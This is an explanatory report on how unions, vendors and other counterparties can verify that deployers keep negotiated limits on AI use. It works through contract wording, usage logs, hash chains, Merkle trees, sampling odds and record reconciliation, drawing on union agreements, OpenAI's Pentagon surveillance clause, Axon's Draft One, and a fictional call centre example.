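# Verifying compliance with negotiated limits on how an AI system is used

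## The parties, the promises and what checking them requires

A usage limit is a negotiated promise not to use an AI system for a stated purpose or with a stated effect. An employer may promise a union not to discipline staff based on an AI's analysis, or a government department may promise an AI vendor not to use the vendor's model for domestic surveillance. Verification means finding out whether the party kept the promise. People do this by reading records, inspecting systems, counting jobs and interviewing staff, and sometimes by taking the dispute to an arbitrator. Most of the methods are older than AI and come from accounting, factory inspection, arms control and computer security. Some of the AI versions exist only as designs.

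The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system and has to keep within the limit. The *counterparty* is whoever received the promise and wants to check it.

### Who promises, who checks, who holds the evidence

In a workplace, the union has to check the employer's promises, but the employer holds nearly all the evidence, including call transcripts, software records and staff lists. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the union contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, requires AI to support workers and not replace them, and that management must notify the union and negotiate before it brings in new AI tools. *It's in Your Contract*, an overview by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the union at ZeniMax, describes a contract at the telephone company Frontier that sets up a structure for dealing with AI tools. That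 is looser, and closer to a promise to talk than to a limit. The NewsGuild, CWA's journalists' branch, told Axios in July 2026 that it had 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions, and one of them, at Politico, had already led to an arbitration.

In some countries, a body with legal powers is also involved. Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, summarises a study of call centres at two telecommunications companies. At the German company, employees elect a works council that has a legal say over monitoring technology. The council got management to consult it before buying new systems and to set out digital plans two years ahead. At the Norwegian company, the union and management could not agree about AI-based monitoring software and the recording of workers' screens. The union went to the national data protection authority, which ruled that the monitoring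 system broke the law. About 11% of American workers had union representation in 2025, according to figures in Axios. The rest have neither a union nor a works council to negotiate for them.

When an AI company supplies a system to a customer, as in the contracts that AI companies have negotiated with the Pentagon, the customer promises to stay within limits and the company (the *vendor*) checks that it does. How much the vendor can check depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, every request passes through them, so the vendor holds at least part of the evidence. If the customer runs the model on its own closed network, the customer holds almost all of the evidence.

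A city that hires a company to run licence plate cameras may also negotiate over who can search the images and for what reasons. The company makes the promises and the city checks them, but the company keeps the search records on its own computers. The people searching may be police officers from elsewhere who have made no promises to the city.

### What union members say they have

Nobody has a full count of the American workers covered by such promises. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports one of the first broad attempts at an estimate. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. It asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, their contract required the employer to do any of six things, such as notifying workers before introducing new tracking tools or letting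 them correct the data collected. Of these members, 38% said their contract had at least one such provision, and 42% did not know. Members reported notification most often, at 23%, while 12% reported a right to correct data.

These figures measure what members believe is in their contracts. Hertel-Fernandez did not read the contracts and warns that members may have an inaccurate or incomplete idea of them. Contrary to Hertel-Fernandez's expectation, 51% of members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier reported a provision, against 36% of those with a contract from 2024 or 2025. The group with the older contracts had only 158 people, and without the contracts it is hard to tell whether the older agreements really contain more on the subject.

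The survey's summary is also more pessimistic than its data about contracts with three or more provisions. It describes them as quite rare for most unions, but the figures in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix* to the survey add up to 18% of all members reporting three or more, nearly half of those who reported any.

None of the survey's six options was a ban on a particular use or a right to inspect. The nearest was a limit on what data the employer may collect, so the survey gives no figure for usage limits in the strict sense. The 42% is probably the most troubling number for anyone who wants to check a limit, because a worker who doesn't know that a rule exists has no reason to report that a manager broke it.

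### A call centre with two limits

A fictional call centre will serve as an example in what follows. It employs 400 agents, 60 of whom specialise in billing disputes. An AI assistant transcribes calls and handles 20,000 requests a day, or about 50 for each agent. The employer's agreement with the union sets two limits. The employer may not use transcripts to score or discipline individuals, and it may not replace the billing-dispute specialists with AI. The *named role* is the group of posts that the agreement protects, which here means the specialists' posts.

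Some existing union agreements contain similar promises. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), the call-centre researcher Sean O'Brady describes managers who want to be rid of someone and go through AI-written transcripts to catch every error that person makes. O'Brady points out that even top performers make mistakes, so a manager can assemble such a file on anyone, and arbitrators who look at it often do not see that it was targeted. Some unions have won agreements that restrict managers from using performance data for discipline, and one agreement forbids keyword searches to track calls. NABET-CWA's *CWA Hotline Workers Win AI Protections* reports a parallel for the second limit. After nine months of bargaining, workers at a care hotline won a three-year contract that includes protections against being replaced by AI.

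The two limits need different evidence. The assistant's records, if the employer keeps them, may show that an agent was scored. Replacement is an effect that shows up in the staff list over months or years, not in any single request to the assistant.

### Correct records and complete records

Suppose the employer gives the union a *usage log*, which is meant to list every request to the assistant with the user, the time and the reason. The union has to find out whether the entries are true and whether any are missing. If a supervisor asked for a list of one agent's mistakes in order to discipline that agent, but entered the reason as "training", the log is incorrect. If the supervisor instead copied the transcript into another program and asked for the list there, the log is incomplete, even if every entry in it is true.

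Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the material and sites that states had declared. Then undeclared material and activities were found at undeclared locations in states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 1993 the agency began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the model for an "additional protocol", a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

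*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the division to AI. Its scheme is meant for treaties between states about computing on thousands of chips, but it fits the call centre well enough. A checker has to show that the declared uses comply and that there are no undeclared ones. For declared uses, the checker confirms that the outputs were produced as claimed, and then that the models, data and code have the properties the rule demands. For undeclared uses, the checker confirms that the records cover all the computing in the known data centres, and then that nobody has a hidden one. The call centre's equivalent of a hidden data centre is a second AI tool that the union has never heard of, which no check of the assistant's log will reveal.

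### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from data. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the usual methods. Any change to the data will almost certainly produce a different fingerprint, and NIST calls the methods secure because nobody can feasibly construct a message to match a given fingerprint or find two messages that share one. The employer could therefore send the union a hash of the day's log every evening without revealing anything about the calls. If the two sides disagreed in March about something that happened in January, the union could compute the hash of the January log the employer produced and compare it with the one on file.

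A *digital signature* lets the recipient of data confirm who signed it and detect later alterations. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also use the signature as evidence before a third party. This makes it useful in arbitration, because an employer that signed the January log cannot easily disown it.

Hashing or signing a record protects it only from that point on. Neither exposes a lie already in the record or a use that nobody wrote down. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a design meant to address this for data centres, though they have not yet built it. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute the hashes, so the operator could not choose what enters the record. The checker would keep the hashes and could later require the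 operator to submit the data behind any of them to a secure facility.

### How many entries to check

The checker need not open every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, and the checker opens *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. The total number of records hardly matters if it is large.

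Suppose that supervisors at the call centre ask for 20 lists of individual agents' mistakes each day, which is 0.1% of the day's requests, and log them all as training. After 30 days the log has 600,000 entries, of which 600 are false. If the union opens 3,200 entries at random, it will very probably find at least one of the false ones.

Now suppose there was only one such request, on one day. If the union opens 3,200 of that day's 20,000 entries, it has a 16% chance of finding the request. To have a 95% chance, it would have to open 19,000. Sampling is much better at finding a habit than a single act, but a single act can be enough for an agent to lose a job. These chances also depend on the union picking the entries itself and being able to recognise a false one, which may take an interview with the supervisor if the entry is marked "training". Sampling the log can't find requests that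 were never logged.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

Any check can fail to find a violation (a *missed breach*) or report one that did not take place (a *false alarm*). Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, and when breaches are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the real breaches that the check finds.

Suppose the union replaces sampling with a program that reads all 20,000 entries and flags the suspicious ones. There are still 20 forbidden requests a day, and the program catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the innocent ones. Each day it will flag 18 real breaches and about 200 harmless requests, so roughly one flag in twelve will be real. If the union files a grievance over every flag, it will lose most of its cases. If it makes the program flag fewer requests to keep false alarms manageable, the program will miss more than the two breaches a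 day it already misses. The usual solution is to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, which requires someone with the right and the time to do so.

### Proving that something never happened

The union can prove a breach with one transcript that has a score next to an agent's name, but to prove there was no breach, the employer would have to account for every transcript, and every person and program that could access one, for as long as the agreement has been in force. Even that would not fully prove it, since a supervisor can read a transcript on screen, take no notes, and mark the agent down from memory a week later.

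Even with inspectors, seals, cameras and treaty rights, the IAEA does not claim to prove a negative, and its glossary of safeguards terms says that absolute assurance is not possible. The strongest conclusion it draws about a country is that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. That conclusion rests on having found no indications of diversion and no indications of undeclared material or activities, and even this takes a lot of work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the states under full safeguards also had an additional protocol in force that year. The agency reached the strongest conclusion for 75 of them. For 61, it could draw a conclusion only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. That is no sign of cheating, but it gives an idea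 of how much harder it is to check that a declaration is complete than that it is correct, even for a checker with far better access than any union has.

Limits on AI may well be harder to verify than limits on fissile material. Cankaya and colleagues note that computing power is much more "dual-use" than fissile material, because the same resource serves both permitted and forbidden ends. The call centre's transcripts pose the same problem on a small scale. A supervisor might open one to settle a customer's complaint, train a new agent or build a case against a current one, and the file looks the same each time.

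The parties can make it easier to verify that something did not happen. If transcripts exist in only one system and nobody can export them, the claim that nobody used a transcript for scoring covers only a finite list of people and the files they opened. The parties can also agree on duties that are easy to check. Baker and colleagues observe that a party may refuse to cooperate with verification, and that an agreement can define the refusal as a violation in itself or let the checker presume a substantive breach from it. At the call centre, one such duty could be to hand over the signed log by the fifth of each month. The union could then show that the January log did not arrive, even if it can never show what happened to a particular transcript that month.

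## Wording a limit so that a breach can be recognised

A duty to hand over a signed log by the fifth of the month is easy to check, because both sides can tell whether the signed log arrived on time. Few usage limits are that clear. "No surveillance" and "no replacement" describe what the counterparty fears, but two parties looking at the same records can still disagree about whether it has happened.

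### The parts of a limit

A complete limit would settle who may not act, with which system and on which data. It would name the forbidden act and the purpose or effect that makes it objectionable, list any exceptions, and give a duration. Negotiators often leave some of these blank. The call centre's first limit, under which the employer may not use transcripts to score or discipline individuals, comes apart like this:

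| Part | In the call centre's first limit | Trace it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The employer | Account names, unless staff share logins |
| System | Not named, so any tool | Purchase records, installed software |
| Data | Call transcripts | Records of who opened which file |
| Act | "Use" | The request and the output |
| Purpose or effect | Scoring or disciplining individuals | A score on file, a disciplinary notice; for a motive, at most a typed reason |
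| Exceptions | None | A register or consent form, if the agreement demands one |
| Duration | The life of the agreement | Dates |

Purpose is the hardest part to check, since usually the only record of it is what the user chose to write down. An effect is easier to see, but it may not be clear why, for example, a post is vacant. Exceptions can be easy to check. A toolkit from the American teachers' union, AFT (2026), reprints a clause from the LEO-GLAM agreement for 2025 to 2029 that bars the employer from using AI to imitate an actual employee's voice or likeness without that employee's written consent. If someone notices an imitation, the remaining check is whether the employer has the signed consent.

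### The surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted its vendors to accept any lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) gives some of the wording. The text of 28 February allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. Users and employees protested, and *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

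On 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

Most of the criticism concerns three phrases, beginning with "intentionally". EFF, the digital rights group, points out that the US government has for years described its mass collection of Americans' communications as incidental to the surveillance of foreigners, and so as unintentional. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million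 users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberately" tracking any of them. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that, with this qualifier, compliance can depend on how somebody characterises a use rather than on what the use does.

A request is sometimes good evidence of intent, as when an analyst asks the model for the names of everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. A limit that depends on intent is harder to check in bulk work, where an analyst asks for patterns in a large dataset and gets results about Americans along with everyone else. A checker could read that request and its output in full and still be unable to call it a breach.

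Tillipman notes that "consistent with applicable laws" could either reinforce the ban or condition it, and thinks the structure of the published language points to the second reading. On that reading, the ban covers only what the law already forbids, and the Pentagon initially decides what that is. Anthropic, by contrast, reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. Laperruque adds that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning that buying commercial data complies with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. Even if OpenAI could see every request, it might therefore not know which rule to compare it with.

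The language on commercial data is the most useful part of the new text to a checker, because purchases leave contracts and invoices. But it forbids deliberate tracking with purchased data, not putting that data into the system, so a checker who finds a broker's dataset on the server must still determine intent. The government has also long maintained, as Laperruque explains, that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching what it has already collected. The clause's mention of "use" helps, but OpenAI has not suggested that the contract defines "tracking" or "monitoring".

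Tillipman suggests that the contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental outputs, or require a specific procedure whenever such an output occurs. Suppose the Pentagon had to file a record each time the system produced information about an identifiable American. A checker who found such an output without a record would have found a breach, whatever the analyst intended.

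### What fixing today's law would settle

OpenAI responds to the worry about legality by saying the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change in law or policy would not loosen the limits. The company also says its own software and staff will check compliance.

A freeze of this kind would be useful because it would tie the contract to the old versions of the rules. That would address an objection in Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, that the Department can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes. It would not address the essay's other objection, that the current rules have wide loopholes. Fortune (2026) describes the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data as murky, and a freeze would not clarify it. The government might also still be able to change its interpretation of a statute whose text is frozen.

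The freeze is also hard to find in the clauses OpenAI has published. None of them contains the words "as they exist today". The weapons clause specifies a version of a Pentagon directive by citing its date, 25 January 2023. The surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" directives and laws without a date that fixes the version. The rest of the contract may contain the freeze, but as Tillipman observes, the public cannot assess how it works without the full agreement.

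The full agreement has been hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. One document, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the phrase. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI presumably knows what it signed, but its employees, its users and the people the limits are meant to protect have to rely on what others tell them.

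### Limits on purpose, capability and data

"No surveillance" limits the purposes an AI system may be used for. Its great advantage is that it covers tools nobody has invented yet and any trick a deployer might think of, while leaving every innocent use open. The drawback is that the checker has to establish why someone used the system as they did.

A limit on capability forbids the system to do a certain thing for anyone, for any reason, as in "No individual scores are computed." The checker can look at the settings, send test requests and search the outputs for scores, without asking about anyone's motives. The City of San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) mentions several prohibitions of roughly this type in the city's existing AI policy, including bans on emotion analysis and covert real-time biometric identification. Such limits suit special-purpose software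 best, because an inspector can see whether it has an emotion-analysis feature. A general language model that can summarise a call can also list the agent's mistakes in it. In practice, the limit therefore has to apply to what the model is allowed to output, and somebody has to maintain the filter that enforces it.

A ban on individual scores also leaves a gap in coverage, because it does not apply to team averages, which can reveal individual scores. The employer can calculate averages for a team with and without one agent, and no individual score is computed until somebody subtracts one total from the other. If a team of ten averages 80, its total is 800. If the same team averages 82 without one agent, the other nine scores total 738, so the missing agent's score is 62.

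"Transcripts are deleted after 30 days" is a limit on data. It covers every purpose and every tool, because nobody can score a transcript that no longer exists. A manager who wants to comb through an agent's calls for errors can search only a month of transcripts instead of several years' worth. The union can check the main system by asking to see a 31-day-old transcript, but it would have to look for copies and backups elsewhere. The limit does not restrict how transcripts are used during the 30 days. It can also destroy the union's evidence. If an agent learns in June that a manager misused a transcript in April, that transcript will already have been deleted.

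Limits on who uses a system or where it runs can also be easier to check, but they may protect less. OpenAI reports that intelligence agencies such as the NSA may not use its services without a new agreement. Much of the checking can be done with a list of accounts, but Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run tasks on its behalf. OpenAI also keeps its models in the cloud and off "edge devices", such as computers on board a weapon. That is easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, but it protects against them only if OpenAI is right that such weapons need the model on board.

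Capability and data limits can forbid too much as well as too little. The ban on individual scores stops a supervisor from using them to help a struggling agent, and the deletion rule removes transcripts that the employer might want for training. Deployers therefore have a legitimate reason to resist such limits, and a union that wants one will probably have to concede something in return.

### "Direct result" and "solely as a result"

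Promises about jobs usually concern an effect of AI use, so the wording has to connect the lost job to the AI. Negotiators can borrow language from an inventory at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, which includes technology provisions from more than 175 union agreements, according to DAIR's *Contract Language*.

AFT's toolkit includes the example of a 2026 memorandum between Eastern Illinois University and its faculty union. The memorandum bars the university from eliminating union-represented positions through layoffs "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools and technologies". The clause does not cover automation other than generative AI (GenAI), or jobs that disappear without a layoff.

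In March 2026, IFPTE Local 21's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Change* (2026) proposed to the city of San José, California, that no employee be "laid off or bumped solely as a result of AI or automation". (A bumped employee loses a post to a more senior colleague whose own post has gone.) The union's shorter draft of 7 May dropped "bumped" and kept "solely". Two weeks later, the city's reply contained no ban on layoffs. It said that where AI was going to lead to workforce reductions, the city would "consider" retraining and reassignment first. KQED's *San José Strike Vote This Week* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagreed on AI in August, after mediation had failed. KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative Labor Deal*, dated 12 October, reports that the tentative deal contains safeguards on AI use. The article does not give their wording, so these sources do not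 establish that the city agreed to "solely".

A union has to show different things to prove a breach, depending on whether the limit says "direct" or "solely". "Direct" is about the steps between the AI and the layoff. If a chatbot takes over an office's enquiries and the university lays off the people who answered them, the link is direct. If the chatbot saves everyone an hour a day, and a year later a dean merges two offices and cuts three posts, the university can say that the merger caused the layoffs. "Solely" is about other causes. A long chain of steps might satisfy it, but one genuine additional reason could defeat the claim.

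Employers usually have another reason for cutting jobs besides AI. In October 2025, before the memorandum, Eastern Illinois eliminated 44 staff positions. The Daily Eastern News (2025) reports that the university blamed falling revenue, including the loss of more than $1 million in federal funding, and above all a decline in international students. If the university faced a similar shortfall after introducing an AI tool, the union would have to separate the tool's effect from the deficit's. Under "direct result", it could at least argue that the deficit explained why the university needed savings and the tool explained why it chose those posts. That argument would probably fail under "solely", because the deficit would also be a cause. WAND News reports that the university had also offered eligible staff 20 weeks' salary to leave voluntarily. People who accept such an offer have not been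 laid off, so neither wording would protect their posts.

In the call centre example, the strength of the union's case can depend on whether the limit says "direct result" or "solely". Suppose the centre employs 60 specialists. Billing disputes fall by a tenth, so the work needs only 54 of them, and the AI assistant then takes on half of the remaining disputes, so it needs only 27. The employer lays off 33 people, and the assistant accounts for 27 of the lost jobs. If the wording is "direct result", the union has a strong case about those 27. If it is "solely", the employer can reply that it weighed both changes in choosing each of the 33 people, and nobody can identify the six who would have lost their jobs anyway.

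The word "sole" causes the same problem in limits on discipline. Both San José's counterproposal and the union's drafts would prohibit AI from being the sole determining factor in disciplining an employee. A manager who reads an AI-written list of errors, briefly considers it and signs the warning letter has arguably added a second factor.

A promise can also be worded so that checking it doesn't require knowing why the employer acted. Under the City University of New York's agreement for 2023–27, also in AFT's toolkit, the instructor of record for every course must hold an Instructional Staff title. The union checks this by comparing the list of courses with the list of titles. The clause does not stop the university from offering fewer courses, enlarging classes or having software grade essays.

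### Rewriting the call centre's limits

The union could replace "the employer may not use transcripts to score or discipline individuals" with something like this:

> The employer will not use software to produce a score, ranking or list of errors for an individual agent from calls or transcripts. It will keep transcripts only in the assistant's system, block exports, and delete each transcript after 30 days unless the transcript is required for a customer complaint or a pending grievance. Every disciplinary notice will list the records the manager consulted, and no notice may rely on a transcript. The employer will give the union a list of all software that processes calls and update it before adding any such software.

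The union can now ask the assistant for an agent's errors and see whether it refuses, look for old transcripts, and read the notices. A score, an unexplained transcript from last winter or an unlisted program is a breach by itself. The new text still does not cover a supervisor who marks an agent down from memory. Nor does it stop someone from working out an agent's results by subtracting team averages, unless the parties also restrict those averages. A manager who wants to keep a particular transcript can also look for a complaint to attach to it. The union would do well to keep the old sentence alongside the new ones and state that the details do not narrow it, because the old sentence covers the cases nobody thought of, even if it is hard to enforce.

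"The employer may not replace the billing-dispute specialists with AI" could become:

> Until this agreement expires, the employer will employ at least 60 full-time billing-dispute specialists, and a specialist will decide every billing dispute. If the number of disputes stays below an agreed level for three months in a row, the minimum falls in proportion.

The union no longer has to prove why a post disappeared. It can count the specialists, though staffing evidence has complications, and look for a specialist's name on each decision. But a name on a decision does not show that a person made it. Laperruque recalls that Israeli personnel using the Lavender targeting system spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target and described their role as a stamp of approval. Sixty specialists could satisfy the clause by approving the assistant's answers all day, even though they would no longer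 be doing their old work.

The last sentence of the new limit is there because no sensible employer would promise to keep 60 specialists however few disputes came in. But it also lets the employer lower the minimum by having the assistant settle customers' complaints before anyone has classified them as billing disputes. To prevent this, the parties would have to define a billing dispute by what the customer asks for when the call begins, and count the calls the assistant handles alone.

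## Usage logs: what they record and how to test them

The union can test the 30-day deletion rule by asking for an old transcript. It needs the assistant's usage log to find out what supervisors did with a transcript during those 30 days.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose a supervisor asks the assistant to go through 50 of one agent's calls and list the mistakes. The software creates an entry when the request arrives. In a good log, the entry might look like this:

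| Field | Entry | What the union could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 418,226 | The entries before and after it |
| User | Supervisor 14 | The list of accounts |
| Time | 12 March, 16:42 | The shift roster |
| Data | 50 transcripts, all from agent 217 | The transcript store's own access record |
| Stated purpose | Training | The training calendar, an interview |
| Model version | Version 4.1, settings of 1 March | The vendor's release notes |
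| Output | The full text of the answer | Any disciplinary notice that resembles it |
| Recipient | Supervisor 14, copied to clipboard | Emails, the agent's personnel file |

The supervisor typed "training", and nobody can disprove that from the purpose field alone. The data field gives more reason to doubt it, because someone preparing a training session would probably pick calls from several agents. When negotiating over the log, the union should therefore care more about recording the data used in each request than about recording a typed reason.

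A typed reason is more useful when the system uses it to decide whether to allow a request. Draft One, a tool from the police equipment company Axon, drafts police reports from body camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer must first declare the type of incident, the level of the charges and whether there was an arrest. By default, the tool blocks drafts about felonies or arrests. If a blocked officer changes the incident type and tries again, the log contains both attempts. The call centre's assistant could likewise block any request marked "discipline" and log the attempt. A supervisor who entered "discipline" at 16:41 and "training" at 16:42 for the same 50 calls would then have to explain the change. However, a supervisor who knows the rule can avoid leaving this evidence by entering "training" the first time.

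The user field fails to identify the person behind a request when people share a login and, increasingly, when the user is a piece of software. Many companies now run AI agents, programs that carry out a task by making a series of requests on their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run these agents on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software, and only 21.9% treat them as users in their own right. The paper also describes how the steps of one task are recorded in different tools' logs, with no link to the request that started them. At the call centre, the transcript store might record only that a reporting program opened 50 files at 16:42. To connect this to the supervisor, the software would have to number every request and pass the number on to each tool it uses.

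The model version matters because an update, or a new instruction in the settings, can turn a transcription tool into a grading tool. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a fuller record for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. It would contain hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text given to the model, along with the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. An auditor could repeat the cleaning to check whether anyone had altered the application before it reached the model. The design relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it runs. According to Bicakci, the record would show which model and rules the agency used, but not whether the evaluation was fair.

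The software has to store each log entry where the supervisor cannot edit it and keep it long enough for someone to use it. It should also record what people do to the log. Axon describes separate entries for downloading or deleting a stored draft and for changing the retention settings. Someone also has to read the log. In July 2025, EFF found no way to export a list of all the officers who had used Draft One, so a reviewer might have had to go through hundreds of individual logs. The 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers every officer.

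### After the output leaves the system

A log of requests usually doesn't record what happens after the answer appears on the screen. The supervisor can then paste the list of mistakes into an email, print it, or retype the worst parts in a letter. Software that controls copying can record some of this, but not someone photographing the screen.

The dispute over Draft One is mostly about this last step. Officers are supposed to correct the AI's draft, sign a statement that they have reviewed it, and move the text into the department's records. EFF found that many officers moved the text by copying and pasting it, and that the draft disappeared when they closed the window. If the final report mentioned a threatening gesture, the officer might have seen one, or the AI might have inferred it from the audio. The log showed only that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement.

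An Axon product manager said at a round table that the company did not store the original draft "by design", to spare its customers "disclosure headaches". Axon said in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that Draft One mirrors the long-standing police practice of saving only the final report. EFF replies that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a report typed in a word processor. EFF has the better argument on the narrow question of checking, because officers must correct the draft and nobody can tell whether they did without seeing it.

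California's SB 524, signed on 10 October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, covers police reports written with AI. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that California was the first state to make officers disclose such use. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report. Keeping the draft as long as the report works better than keeping it for a fixed number of months, because the evidence is still there if someone disputes the report. The call centre's employer could likewise keep the log entries behind a disciplinary notice for as long as the notice stays on file.

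Axon has since designed a feature, off by default, that stores original drafts. An optional setting deletes each draft along with the footage it came from. Axon advises departments not to use this setting if they keep reports longer than footage. A California department that overlooked this advice and turned the setting on could break the law.

Before Draft One writes a draft, officers can type or dictate extra details for it to include. The log shows that an officer did this, but the system does not keep the officer's words. Even with the stored first draft, a defence lawyer may be unable to tell whether the AI invented a false detail or the officer supplied it. An officer can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the tool asks for a signature. A reviewer who wants to know how often officers use Draft One should therefore count requests, not signatures.

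### Making later changes visible

An employer that controls the log can change it after a complaint. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes detectable, usually by chaining the entries with hashes. The software computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

In a toy version of this, the day's log has four entries, which the software has turned into the numbers 12, 35, 8 and 41. The toy hash multiplies the previous result by 7, adds the next entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from zero, the results are 12, 19, 41 and 28. The employer sends the union the number 28 that evening. If someone later changes the second entry from 35 to 36, the results become 12, 20, 48 and 77, and the union can see that 77 doesn't match the 28 it has on file.

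This toy version is easy to cheat, because if the forger also changes the last entry from 41 to 92, the final result is 28 again. With the hashes in NIST's standard, nobody can feasibly find a compensating change like that. But even a good hash gives no protection if the chain never leaves the employer's computers, because the employer can rewrite an entry and recompute everything after it. If the union holds a copy of the original last hash, it can detect the change.

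A chain is also clumsy for checking single entries. To confirm that one entry belongs to the day's log, the union may need to see thousands of others. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It hashes each entry.
2. It hashes the hashes of A and B together, and does the same for C and D.
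3. It hashes those two results together. The final hash is called the *root*, and the employer deposits it with the union.

If the union wants to check entry C, the employer hands over C itself, along with the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The union hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the root on file. It never sees the other three entries. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so for the call centre's 20,000 daily requests, the employer has to supply only 15 hashes with each entry.

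Log entries are fairly predictable, so a union official could discover the contents of D by hashing every combination of agent and minute of the day until one matched D's hash. The software prevents this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it.

If entry C passes the check, the union knows that C was in the log in exactly this form when the employer deposited the root. Like any hash, the root cannot show that an entry states a false purpose or that a request bypassed the log. The employer can also alter the log during the day and deposit a root for the altered version in the evening. More frequent deposits leave less time for such changes, and because a root is only a short string of characters, the software could send one every minute.

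### Reconciling the log with other records

To find requests missing from the log, the union needs a second record that the people who control the log do not also control. Comparing the two records is called *reconciliation*.

The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list the reports its officers had written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, whose reports carry a sentence disclosing the use of AI, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Frederick, Colorado, were struggling to find theirs when Axon's representative happened to mention that the company tracked them internally, and exported the data. A checker could find reports that lack the disclosure by comparing a list like Axon's with the results of a keyword search, since those reports would appear only on Axon's list.

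For the call centre, the obvious second record is the vendor's bill. Suppose the log has 600,000 entries for the month, and supervisors made another 600 requests through a route that isn't logged. The bill would show 600,600 requests, but the employer could explain the 0.1% gap as failed requests that the software sent twice.

The bill may also count tokens, the pieces of words in which models process text. If an ordinary request uses 1,500 tokens, the logged requests add up to 900 million. A request for a list of one agent's mistakes uses far more, because the model has to read many transcripts. If it reads 50 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, that takes 100,000 tokens, so the 600 hidden requests add up to 60 million. This gap is almost 7% of the logged total, which repeated ordinary requests will hardly explain. A single hidden request would still be too small to distinguish from normal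 variation. If the employer pays a flat fee per user, the bill does not show token use, and the union would have to ask for the vendor's usage totals. It should get them directly from the vendor, because an employer that edits logs could also alter the invoice.

The flat-fee bill is still useful for checking the number of accounts. If the vendor charges for 440 accounts and the centre has 400 agents and 20 supervisors, the employer has 20 accounts to explain. Some may belong to trainers, technicians or software.

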